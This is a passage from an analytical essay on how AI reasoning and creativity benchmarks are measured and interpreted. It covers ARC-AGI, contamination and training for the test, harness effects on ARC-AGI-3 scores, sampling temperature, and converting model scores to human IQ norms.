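2. judge whether five pairs of grids follow it
3. make up a new example
4. repair a faulty example
5. work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

Five models from 2026, mostly on low reasoning settings, solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way but passed all five of the other tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tests on more than 8% of them.

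Even a solver who knows the rule is less likely to pass five tests than one, which explains part of the drop. The researchers checked this with GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had already passed all five tests once. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it tried each of the five tests once, and in 20.2% when it tried a single test five times. At least for these puzzles, most of the failures seem to come from ordinary unreliability, and only a few from having to use the rule in a new way.

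The same paper reports that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was correct but one of its other answers was wrong, the program's output matched that answer only 21% of the time. I don't find this figure very informative, because a correct program's output should almost never match a wrong answer. It does suggest that the model could find the rule on one occasion and still make a mistake on another. The model answered each question in a fresh session, without seeing the program it had written.

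Researchers can also look for the rule inside a model. Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity just after it had read a puzzle's examples. They tested whether two puzzles that needed the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, produced more similar activity than two that needed different operations. In the layer with the clearest pattern, the same-operation puzzles were more similar in 73% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. The figure fell only to 72% when the researchers compared puzzles whose grids looked alike, so the model seems to represent something about the operation and not just the appearance of the grids. This doesn't establish that the model uses that information to answer.

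To find out, researchers have to change a model's internal activity and see whether the answer changes. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does this in small models solving letter-string problems, by copying activity between prompts that follow different rules. The experiments also show that a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model missed the whole pattern. After two examples of a rule that moves the first letter back by one, a Gemma model always got the unchanged last letter right but the new first letter only 24% of the time.

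## Memorised items and training for the test

A model can also answer correctly by remembering the answer. Articles about the Remote Associates Test (RAT) often use *cottage*, *swiss* and *cake* as an example, so a model that answers *cheese* may have read the solution. Contamination means that a model's training data contain test items, their answers or close copies. Developers can also train a model on the same type of puzzle without using the test's own items, which is harder to detect and affects the score differently.

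### What exposure does to a score

| What the model trained on | Example from the RAT | What a right answer may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| The item itself | *cottage, swiss, cake*, with the answer | Recall |
| A close copy | *cottage, cream, cake*, with the answer | Recall of a similar item |
| Many other items of the same type | Thousands of other triples, with answers | Practised skill at this kind of puzzle |

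If a model recalls the answer to one item, we learn nothing about how it would do on the next. If the item is a close copy of one it has memorised, the recalled answer may be right or wrong, depending on what changed. A model that trained on thousands of other triples may really be good at finding linking words, and its score then measures that skill fairly. But the score is weaker evidence of creativity, because the people whose results established what the test measures had not practised on thousands of triples.

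People improve with practice too. In 2007, John Hausknecht and colleagues pooled 50 studies of people who retook ability tests and found an average gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The gain was larger when people retook the identical test or had coaching. We can't use this figure to estimate how much practice adds to a model's score, because a developer can generate millions of practice items, while a person might work through a few dozen.

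### Looking for leaked items

*Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) cites a survey that found contamination levels of 1% to 45% across widely used benchmarks. Suppose a model would get half of a test's items right without any leak, and gets every leaked item right. It would score 50.5% if 1% of the items leaked and 72.5% if 45% did.

That is close to the worst case, because a model may forget a leaked item or may have been able to solve it anyway. *Hubble* (2025) gives cleaner evidence, because its researchers planted test items in the training data of models they built to study memorisation. One of the tests was WinoGrande, which has pairs of nearly identical sentences with different answers. In a made-up example, "it" refers to the piano in "The piano didn't fit through the door because it was too wide", but to the door if *wide* is changed to *narrow*. The researchers planted only one sentence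 from each pair. Training on it raised the models' scores on that sentence but did not help them with the other, so the leak did not improve the skill being tested. Much larger models might carry more over from one sentence to the other.

Outsiders can't plant items in a commercial model, so they have to look for traces of a leak. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tries three methods on six models and MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge:

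- searching the web for the questions
- rewording the questions to see whether accuracy falls
- checking whether the models can reproduce the original wording of the questions and answer options

The third method found signs of memorisation in 55.9% of science and mathematics questions, about 38 percentage points more than the web search had found. The paper concludes that web searches badly underestimate contamination. Some of the difference could come from something other than memorisation, since general chemistry knowledge learned in training can be enough for a model to guess some of the missing words in a chemistry question.

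*CresOWLve* (2026), a benchmark of creative puzzles in Russian and English, uses a quiz instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved 580 of the puzzles in Russian but not in English. The researchers had another model make slightly reworded copies of each puzzle and asked Gemini to pick the original wording. When every option was a reworded copy, Gemini usually gave the correct answer, "none of the above". The researchers then put the real puzzle in a position that Gemini rarely picked, and concluded from the results that it had probably seen the puzzles in training. The check is sensible, but the originals might also stand out because they read more naturally than the copies. Recognising a question also doesn't prove that the model remembered its answer.

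These methods all check for particular items or their wording, so none would reveal that a developer had trained a model on a million new puzzles of the same type.

### Creativity tests

A model can benefit from lists of unusual uses that people have posted online when it takes the Alternative Uses Test (AUT), even though the test has no answer key to leak. A person who repeats a clever use for a brick from such a list gets the same mark as the person who thought of it.

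Schapiro and colleagues write in a footnote that researchers have "observed" leakage with the AUT, which is a strong word for what the kind of experiment they cite could show. They cite Claire Stevenson and colleagues' *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test* (2022), an early comparison of a language model with people. Stevenson's team collected 820 answers from GPT-3 about uses for a book, a fork and a tin can, for which they already had people's answers. OpenAI has never released GPT-3's training data, so outsiders can't check whether a particular use for a tin can was in it. Even an answer that matches a web page word for word might be a coincidence, because different people often think of the same use.

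The indirect evidence for leakage is stronger. The test has used the same sort of household objects for decades. *CreativityPrism* uses 21 objects, including a brick, a paperclip and a shoe, taken from an earlier study because it had at least 20 human-rated uses for each one. That study's repository is public, so any later model could have trained on it, though nobody has shown that one did.

Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), in *CREATE*, also say that models have often seen the standard creativity items, unlike the people who take the tests. Their benchmark replaces bottles and bricks with 931 questions generated from a database of facts. One asks how the racing driver Sebastian Vettel is connected to someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. A model gets credit for finding many different connections, and more for specific ones, so a shared nationality earns little. Hardly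 anyone will have published a list of answers to that question. But a model still has to know a lot about racing drivers and their partners, so a higher score may reflect more stored facts rather than a better ability to connect them.

Another defence is to use a test whose items are not online. The publisher of the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking (TTCT) sells the forms and does not post them, which makes it less likely that GPT-4 had seen the exact questions before Guzik and colleagues tested it. The defence has three weaknesses:

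- Researchers and textbooks have described the activities for sixty years. One of them asks for unusual uses of an object, so anything a model has learned about the AUT helps there as well.
- Anyone who types a form into a commercial chatbot gives the company a copy of it.
- A model can recall a rare idea from somewhere on the web and earn originality points without ever having seen the form.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

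François Chollet designed ARC-AGI with training for the test in mind. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. A chess program can beat every human player and be unable to learn draughts. Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without its weights and some of its averaging, his formula is:

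intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are the useful knowledge a system has before it starts a task. Experience is the useful information it gains from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the practice covered.

Suppose two systems both solve 80% of a new type of puzzle (the numbers here are invented). The first knew little beforehand and saw only a few examples, so its priors and experience add up to 0.2, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. Dividing the difficulty by that sum gives 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The second practised on a million similar puzzles, so its priors and experience add up to 0.6. The generalisation difficulty is only 0.2 because the test looks much like the practice, and the result is 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33. Both systems got the same score, but training for the test gave the second a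 lower result by reducing the generalisation difficulty and adding to its experience.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defined them using the shortest possible computer program for each task, and no general method can find that program. ARC-AGI tries to control them through its design instead. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe how:

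- **Priors.** The puzzles need no language or facts about the world. They assume only "core knowledge", such as what an object is, basic spatial relations and simple arithmetic. Children usually have this knowledge before they are four, so people and programs can start from roughly the same place.
- **Experience.** Each puzzle has its own rule and typically only three examples. Practising one puzzle shouldn't give away the rule of another.
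- **Hidden puzzles.** Version 2 has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. Commercial models take the semi-private set over the internet, so those puzzles could leak to the companies. The private set decides the final scores in a yearly competition that runs offline.

With unlimited computation, a program could try enormous numbers of possible rules. To discourage this kind of brute force, the competition restricts computing, and the *Leaderboard* from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, plots each score against the cost per puzzle.

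Cost per puzzle is a poor substitute for the denominator in Chollet's fraction, though, because it leaves out everything that happened before the test. A model trained on trillions of words and every public ARC puzzle may solve a new one for a few cents.

### From 33% to 98.5%

The best score on version 1 was only 33% when the first yearly competition opened in June 2024, more than four years after Chollet published it. According to ARC Prize (2024), the best score rose to 55.5% during the competition. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced on its blog that OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, had made a breakthrough, scoring 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation. OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this because those puzzles are meant to teach the format and the core knowledge.

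In March 2025, ARC Prize announced version 2, which has the same format but harder puzzles. The later scores in this table come from ARC Prize (2025) and ARC Prize's *Results*, except for the last row, which comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date | System | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | – | 24.03% |
| Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
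| Dec 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software from Poetiq | – | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Dec 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, competition winner | – | 91.25% |

The competition winners' scores are from the private set, so they are not exactly comparable with those of the commercial models.

Version 1 no longer separates the leading models. By November 2026, ten entries in ARC Prize's results had scored exactly 98.5% on it, though their scores on version 2 ranged from 89.2% to 95.8%. Version 1 still separates weaker models. Reflection's Beam 1.0, from October 2026, scored 74.0% on version 1 and 23.5% on version 2.

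The offline competition is the best evidence that leaked puzzles don't explain these gains. ARC Prize's rules require competitors to publish their code and bar internet access during the test, so their systems can't use GPT or Claude. Competitors get feedback during the contest from the semi-private set, so they can't tune a system to the private puzzles. Under these rules, Chen's 2026 entry scored 91.25%, nearly four times the previous winner's score. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%, the target set by ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*.

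### When hidden puzzles resemble public ones

Ordinary overfitting occurs when a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. A hidden test set reveals this, because memorised answers don't help with puzzles the model hasn't seen. Chollet and colleagues describe another kind, knowledge-dependent overfitting, that a hidden set can miss. If the hidden puzzles are similar enough to the public ones, a model trained on a lot of public ARC material can do well on both. Its score then overstates how well it would handle an unfamiliar kind of task.

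Their evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives models grids of digits with instructions that mention neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, Gemini nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. If it had assigned ARC's ten colours to the digits at random, it would have got both right about once in 90 tries.

This is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC puzzles, which isn't surprising, since the public ones have been online since 2019. It doesn't show that Gemini had seen the hidden puzzle it was working on, or that knowing the colours helped. Chollet and colleagues think this kind of overfitting helps models solve ARC puzzles, but they can't tell how much it helps or whether it was deliberate.

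One rough way to estimate the effect is to change the familiar format. When Beger and colleagues swapped the digits for symbols, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell.

The other way to detect memorised puzzles is to compare a model's scores on public and hidden ones. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes an analysis by Poetiq, the company behind the 54% score, in which many models did significantly worse on the semi-private puzzles than on the public ones. Contamination is a likely cause, but the sets may also differ in difficulty. Poetiq expected a smaller drop on version 2, whose sets are more evenly matched. The comparison can't detect training on the task type, which would raise a model's scores on both sets and leave no gap between them.

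The hidden puzzles were still new, so the models must have worked out rules they had never seen. They couldn't have looked up the answers to unpublished puzzles or filled in 95.8% of the grids correctly by luck. Chollet and colleagues accept much of this, writing that reasoning models have shown some fluid intelligence and can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know.

The reply does not justify the original interpretation of a high score. ARC-AGI was supposed to test how a system copes with tasks that nobody had prepared it for, but NVARC made heavy use of computer-generated puzzles to prepare its winning system in 2025. A student who has practised algebra for years and passes an exam full of new equations knows algebra, but her result is little evidence of how quickly she would pick up a new subject. Vakde, who wrote a small ARC solver, also points out in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in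 67 cents* that every concept the evaluation puzzles need already appears in the training puzzles. That was partly intended, because the public puzzles are supposed to introduce the core knowledge, but it means that a high score now shows that a system can find new rules in a familiar format, using familiar concepts.

Another hidden set of the same kind of puzzle would test only skill at that kind of puzzle, whereas a new format might test more. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. The games also require exploration and planning, so the gap can't all be due to overfitting.

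### Small models that only solve ARC puzzles

Several researchers have built small systems that learn only from ARC puzzles. These systems can't hold a conversation or write an essay.

| System | How it works | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | A network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's model | A small network trained from scratch for 67 cents | 44% | 7% |
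| CompressARC | A network with 76,000 parameters that starts afresh on each puzzle | 20–34% | 4% |

CompressARC is the most extreme case, with no training data except the puzzle it is solving. For about twenty minutes, it adjusts itself to find the shortest description that reproduces the puzzle's grids, on the principle that a short description is likely to capture the rule.

Neural networks aren't essential either. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a program that searches for short rules using hand-written pattern detectors. It solved 13.33% of the public version 2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC's network, which had won the 2025 competition with 24.03%, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard.

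These results partly support ARC-AGI, because Chollet wanted puzzles solvable with little prior knowledge, and CompressARC solves some of them with almost none. By his definition of intelligence, its 20% could be more impressive than a much higher score from a model trained on most of the internet. But designers can also build prior knowledge into a solver, which complicates the comparison. AlexNot's makers wrote core knowledge into its pattern detectors by hand, and CompressARC's structure reflects its makers' ideas about grids.

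The results also weaken the case for treating an ARC score as a sign of general ability. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on version 1, higher than any system before the 2024 competition. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a far larger general-purpose model from October 2026, scored 22.7% on version 1 and 1.9% on version 2. The scores may not come from the same set of puzzles, but nobody would conclude that the smaller model is more capable overall.

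Version 2 was much harder for the small models at first, but Faisal reports that by December 2026, a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on its public leaderboard. This was close to the 37.6% scored a year earlier by Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model at the time.

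## How test conditions change a model's score

GPT-5.6's low score on the ARC-AGI-3 games was probably due in part to the test software, which threw away the model's private reasoning after every move.

A person taking a test can see, remember and usually take notes. A language model starts each request with only what the software around it sends. This software, called the harness, controls what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it may use. Testers therefore have to decide whether they are testing the model alone, the model with the memory its company normally gives it, or a whole system built around the model. The choice matters a great deal in a game that takes hundreds of moves, but hardly at all when the task is to name ten nouns in one reply.

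### A game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and keeps another 55 for its competition. Each turn, the player gets a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and replies with one action. The actions are five keys, an undo and a click on a cell, and most games use only some of them. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

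Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe several levels of a public game called ls20. A player has to work out roughly the following:

1. The keys move the player, who carries a symbol.
2. The symbol has to match a target before the player reaches the goal, and touching a certain marker rotates it.
3. Moving uses up energy. Level 2 has refuelling stations, but each works only once.
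4. In level 3, another marker changes the symbol's colour.
5. In level 5, the rotation marker moves around, so the player has to time the contact before the energy runs out.

Someone pressing keys at random would win the first level of ls20, an ARC-AGI-3 game, about once in 355 tries. Playing from a wrong idea of the game can work just as badly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 mistook it for Breakout, the arcade game with a bat and a ball, and scored 0%.

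### From moves to a score

A model gets full marks only if it finishes the levels in about as few actions as people do. The measure is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For each level the model completes, the score is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the number a typical first-time human player took. A level the model doesn't finish scores 0. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions.

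Later levels are harder and count for more. If a game has n levels and the model completes the first k, the game score is

E = min( (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + … + n) )

RHAE is the average of E over all the games, as a percentage. Here is an invented game with four levels:

| Level (and weight) | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
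| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (capped) |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 40 | Not finished | 0 |

The weighted sum is 1.15 + 2 + 0.75 + 0 = 3.9, and dividing it by the total weight of 10 gives the model a score of 39%. The first term in the formula limits a model that finishes three of these four levels to 6/10, or 60%. Without that limit, a model that played those three levels much faster than people would score 69%.

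Because of the squaring, small inefficiencies lower the score a lot. A model that finished every level of every game but always took 26% more actions than people would score 63%. Another model could get the same score by playing very efficiently but failing many of the last levels, so the total alone doesn't distinguish the two.

The scoring rule has also varied. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of up to 1.32. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* and *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scorer, both put the limit at 1.15. ARC Prize also used to compare models with the second-best person on each level, and now compares them with the median person. A model that takes 14 actions on a level, the same number as the median person, scores 100% under the current rule. If the second-best person took 10 actions, the model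 would have scored 51% under the old rule.

### One model in four harnesses

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same short prompt. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, asks for one action, and explains that the whole reply will carry over to the next turn. The model can therefore leave notes for itself in its replies, but it has no tools.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems the test harness caused for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model. The model generates private reasoning before it replies, and the harness discarded that reasoning after each action. This left the model with its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even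 at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 frames, while people take about 50 actions to complete one level of a public game called vc33.

OpenAI reran the public games with the private reasoning retained and with compaction, which summarises the older part of a conversation instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output was about a sixth as long. OpenAI gives a score only for the two settings together, so the effect of each is unknown.

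The result also casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis. In May 2026, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and concluded that the models identified what an action did but failed to work out from it how the game worked. In a game with mirrors, for example, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect but kept returning to ideas from Tetris, Frogger and Pong. A person who lost their train of thought after every move might well do the same. OpenAI found similar errors in GPT-5.6 Sol and traced many of them to the harness.

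Zeng and colleagues tested the same model, on the same 25 public games, in two more elaborate harnesses. The first was Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which lets a model save notes and run code. The second was their own system, Schema, which works in a loop:

1. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
2. Schema replays every past move through the program and reports any wrong predictions, so that the model can correct it.
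3. The model uses the program to search for a winning sequence of moves, which costs no actions in the real game.
4. Schema plays the sequence one move at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

These are GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public games at its maximum reasoning effort:

| Harness | What the model has besides the current frame | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Recent moves and its own replies | 13.3% |
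| OpenAI's two settings | Its past reasoning and summaries of older moves | 38.3% |
| Codex | Saved notes and the ability to run code | 62.3% |
| Schema | A tested program of the game and search tools | 96.7% |

The model was the same in all four rows. Some of the gain with Schema comes from ordinary search software, which can try thousands of routes without making a move. When the researchers removed Claude Opus 4.8's planning tools on the ten longest games, its score fell from 72.9% to 59.2%.

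Public games are also a weaker test, because anyone building a harness can study them first. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions. Schema clearly does more than replay solutions. It also helped GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, at medium reasoning effort, win 19 of 21 text games from another benchmark, up from 11 without it. But Zeng and colleagues report no results on ARC Prize's hidden games, and it is unclear how their scores would carry over. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the public games easier than the hidden ones, while ARC Prize's testing policy says they are harder than the semi-private ones.

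### GPT-6 Astra and later models

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two harnesses. One was the standard harness. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, the same two features that OpenAI had recommended in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it replies. The costs here are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

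| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results in each harness, but they come from different effort levels. When both harnesses use the same effort level, the adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort.

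In these games, keeping earlier work mattered more than thinking longer about each move. Reasoning effort made a large difference only in the standard harness, where going from medium to maximum raised the score by 24 points. It also nearly halved the cost, because the model solved the games in fewer actions and needed fewer requests. In the adapter, the scores hardly changed. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so the gap between 98.4% and 99.9% could easily be chance. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none".

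On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored two months before. Many reports, including one by TNW, instead compared Sol's score with the 99.9% that Astra scored with the adapter. ARC Prize also announced that Astra had used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That figure probably comes from the run with the adapter, because a model that efficient across all the games would score well above 62.7%.

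Newer models have reached similar scores. ARC Prize's results table lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100.00% for GPT-6.2 in November. The table has one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and no column for the harness. GPT-6's 99.95% matches the adapter run, while GPT-5.6's 7.78% comes from the standard harness. Reading the column as a history of progress therefore means comparing scores from different test conditions. The three newer scores probably come from adapters too. If so, they don't show whether these models would beat Astra's 62.7% with only their own notes to rely on.

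Low scores in the table are just as hard to interpret. Inkling 2 Small, a November 2026 model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 score may be low because the model is bad at exploring unfamiliar games, or mostly because it lacked a memory of its earlier reasoning.

### Which question each score answers

ARC Prize wants its official scores to reflect how a model copes with tasks that nobody has prepared it for. If every company could bring its own harness, the software around the model, some of them could build human insight about the games into it. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of a harness that researchers at Duke University built while looking at only three public games. ARC Prize then tried it on the others. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. Using the same minimal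 harness for every model keeps such help out and makes models easier to compare, since a higher score can't come from a better harness.

OpenAI replies that it trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and Codex both let them do so. On this view, the standard harness tests a version of the model that few people use. Identical conditions can also affect models differently, just as banning glasses from an exam would make the marks depend partly on eyesight. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a dispute about whether the conditions were identical, specifically whether ARC Prize had reached OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface offered.

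The headline comparison is also flawed because the two models were tested under different conditions. Sol scored 38.3% on public games with OpenAI's settings, while Claude Opus 5 officially scored 30.2% on semi-private games. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort because the testing window was short.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, and its post also urges developers to move to its newer interface, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra on hidden games support the post's main point. The Duke experiment is good evidence against crediting a model with somebody else's strategy, but much weaker evidence against letting a model keep its own earlier reasoning, which contains only what it worked out itself. The adapter also seems fairer for comparisons with people, since the people who set the baseline could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

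The standard harness is still useful because its scores depend partly on how well a model takes notes, a skill that helps in any task that exceeds the model's memory. A model that works out a rule but doesn't write it down will lose it. ARC Prize observed that Astra recorded the rules of a game in a compact shorthand it invented, and better notes may account for some of its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

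ARC Prize now accepts both conditions and says that they "answer different evaluation questions". With specialised systems such as Schema included, there are at least three:

| Harness | Question the score answers |
|---|---|
| Standard | How well does the model play when its own notes are its main memory? |
| Provider Adapter | How well does it play with the memory features its company offers? |
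| Schema and similar systems | How well can a system built around the model play such games? |

Someone choosing a model for a product that already retains reasoning would want the adapter score. Someone asking how much damage a determined group could do with a model would also want to know about the third kind, because the group can build its own harness.

### Text, images and temperature

People see the games as coloured pictures, while the standard interface sends models each frame as text. On the ConceptARC puzzles, o3 got more than twice as many grids right from text as from images, so showing a model the same pictures people see could put it at a disadvantage.

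It is less clear whether difficulty reading the grids limits models' scores in the games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception rather than planning. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception isn't the limit, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game through the same text interface. But the Duke harness used in that experiment let the model run Python code on its past frames, and code can find and count objects that a model might misread. The experiment therefore shows that the text contains enough information, but it doesn't show that models read the text as easily as people read a picture.

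Creativity tests have a setting with no human counterpart. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the temperature T changes those probabilities before the software picks one. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model has only two candidates for the next noun in its list, *dog* at 80% and *quasar* at 20%:

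| Temperature | *dog* | *quasar* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |

A higher temperature makes unusual words more likely, which could raise a model's score on the Divergent Association Task (DAT) without any change to the model. GPT-4's average in the comparison with 100,000 people came from the highest temperature the researchers tried. But studies disagree about how temperature affects scores, even for GPT-4, so no single adjustment can correct for it.

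Trying several temperatures and reporting the best result also favours the model, because each person takes the test under one set of conditions. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the temperature in advance, or by choosing it on one set of runs and reporting the score from another.

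## Comparing models with human norms

A raw score, such as 28 right answers out of 35, means little without a norm, which is the set of scores from a reference group of people. AI companies compare their models' scores with people's. For example, Sühr and colleagues note that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's exam results with the distribution of people's scores. Journalists report IQs for models, and benchmark makers publish a figure for "human" performance. All these comparisons depend on who the people were and how the testers reduced those people's results to one number.

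### From a raw score to an IQ

An IQ is a person's rank in the population, expressed on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. To work one out, psychologists:

1. give the test to a sample that represents the population, say 1,000 adults
2. find the share of the sample that scored below the new test taker, say 97.7%
3. look up how far above the mean that rank lies on a bell curve, here 2 standard deviations
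4. convert the result: 100 + 15 × 2 = 130

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | Share of people below | People at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 84% | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 97.7% | 1 in 44 |
| 136 | 2.4 | 99.2% | 1 in 122 |
| 145 | 3 | 99.87% | 1 in 741 |

Because an IQ is a rank, someone with an IQ of 130 isn't 30% more intelligent than the average person.

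The number is useful because people's scores on different mental tests correlate, typically at about 0.5. At that correlation, we would expect a person with an IQ of 130 on one test to get about 115 on another (100 + 0.5 × 30), give or take 13 points.

That calculation uses a correlation measured among people, which may not hold for models. OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on an online IQ test in 2025, which would put a person above 99% of the population. But when Beger and colleagues showed o3 the ConceptARC puzzles as images, it got 29% of the grids right, while ordinary participants got 73%. It would be very surprising if a person with an IQ of 136 did that badly on puzzles designed to be easy.

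### Published IQs for models

The best-known IQ scores for models come from Maxim Lott's website TrackingAI, which uses two sets of questions. One is Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, a free online test with 35 visual puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices. The other is a private set that Lott keeps offline so that models can't train on it.

Early models often misread the pictures, so Lott described the Mensa puzzles in words, precisely enough for "a smart blind person" to draw them (*AIs ranked by IQ*). ChatGPT-4 then averaged 13 correct answers out of 35. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 got 25 correct. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reported that this was a higher score than nine in ten people would get.

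These are some of the later scores:

| Date | Model | Public Mensa test | Private questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (with vision) | 145 | – |
| April 2026 | Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | – | 136 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 130 |

The 2025 scores come from CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, the April 2026 scores from Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026), and the July scores from ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026).

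o3 scored 20 points lower on the private questions than on the public ones. Contamination could explain that, since the Mensa puzzles have been online for years, but the private questions may also be harder. The gap has since narrowed. In July 2026, 凤凰网科技's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026) put the leading models' public scores above 140, only a few points more than GPT-5.6's private score. This doesn't show that contamination has become less of a problem, because Mensa Norway's scale stops at 145. A model with a private score of 136 can't have a gap of more than 9 points.

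The conversion to an IQ is the weakest part. Mensa Norway gives one point per puzzle and reports an IQ between 85 and 145. If a score of 25 is higher than nine in ten people's, it corresponds to an IQ of about 119, and each of the ten remaining puzzles adds about 2.6 points. But Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 147, above the test's maximum. Either that figure is wrong or TrackingAI uses its own conversion.

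Calculating a proper IQ from the private questions would require a representative group of people to have answered them. Volunteers from the internet would not be enough. Astral Codex Ten's *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs* describes a survey of paid online workers who should have been about average but reported SAT scores corresponding to an IQ of 134. CryptoSlate pointed out in 2025 that TrackingAI had not explained how it converted scores to IQs. I would use the private scores to rank models against one another and ignore the claim that GPT-5.6 is smarter than 99% of people.

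### Ceilings, time limits and old norms

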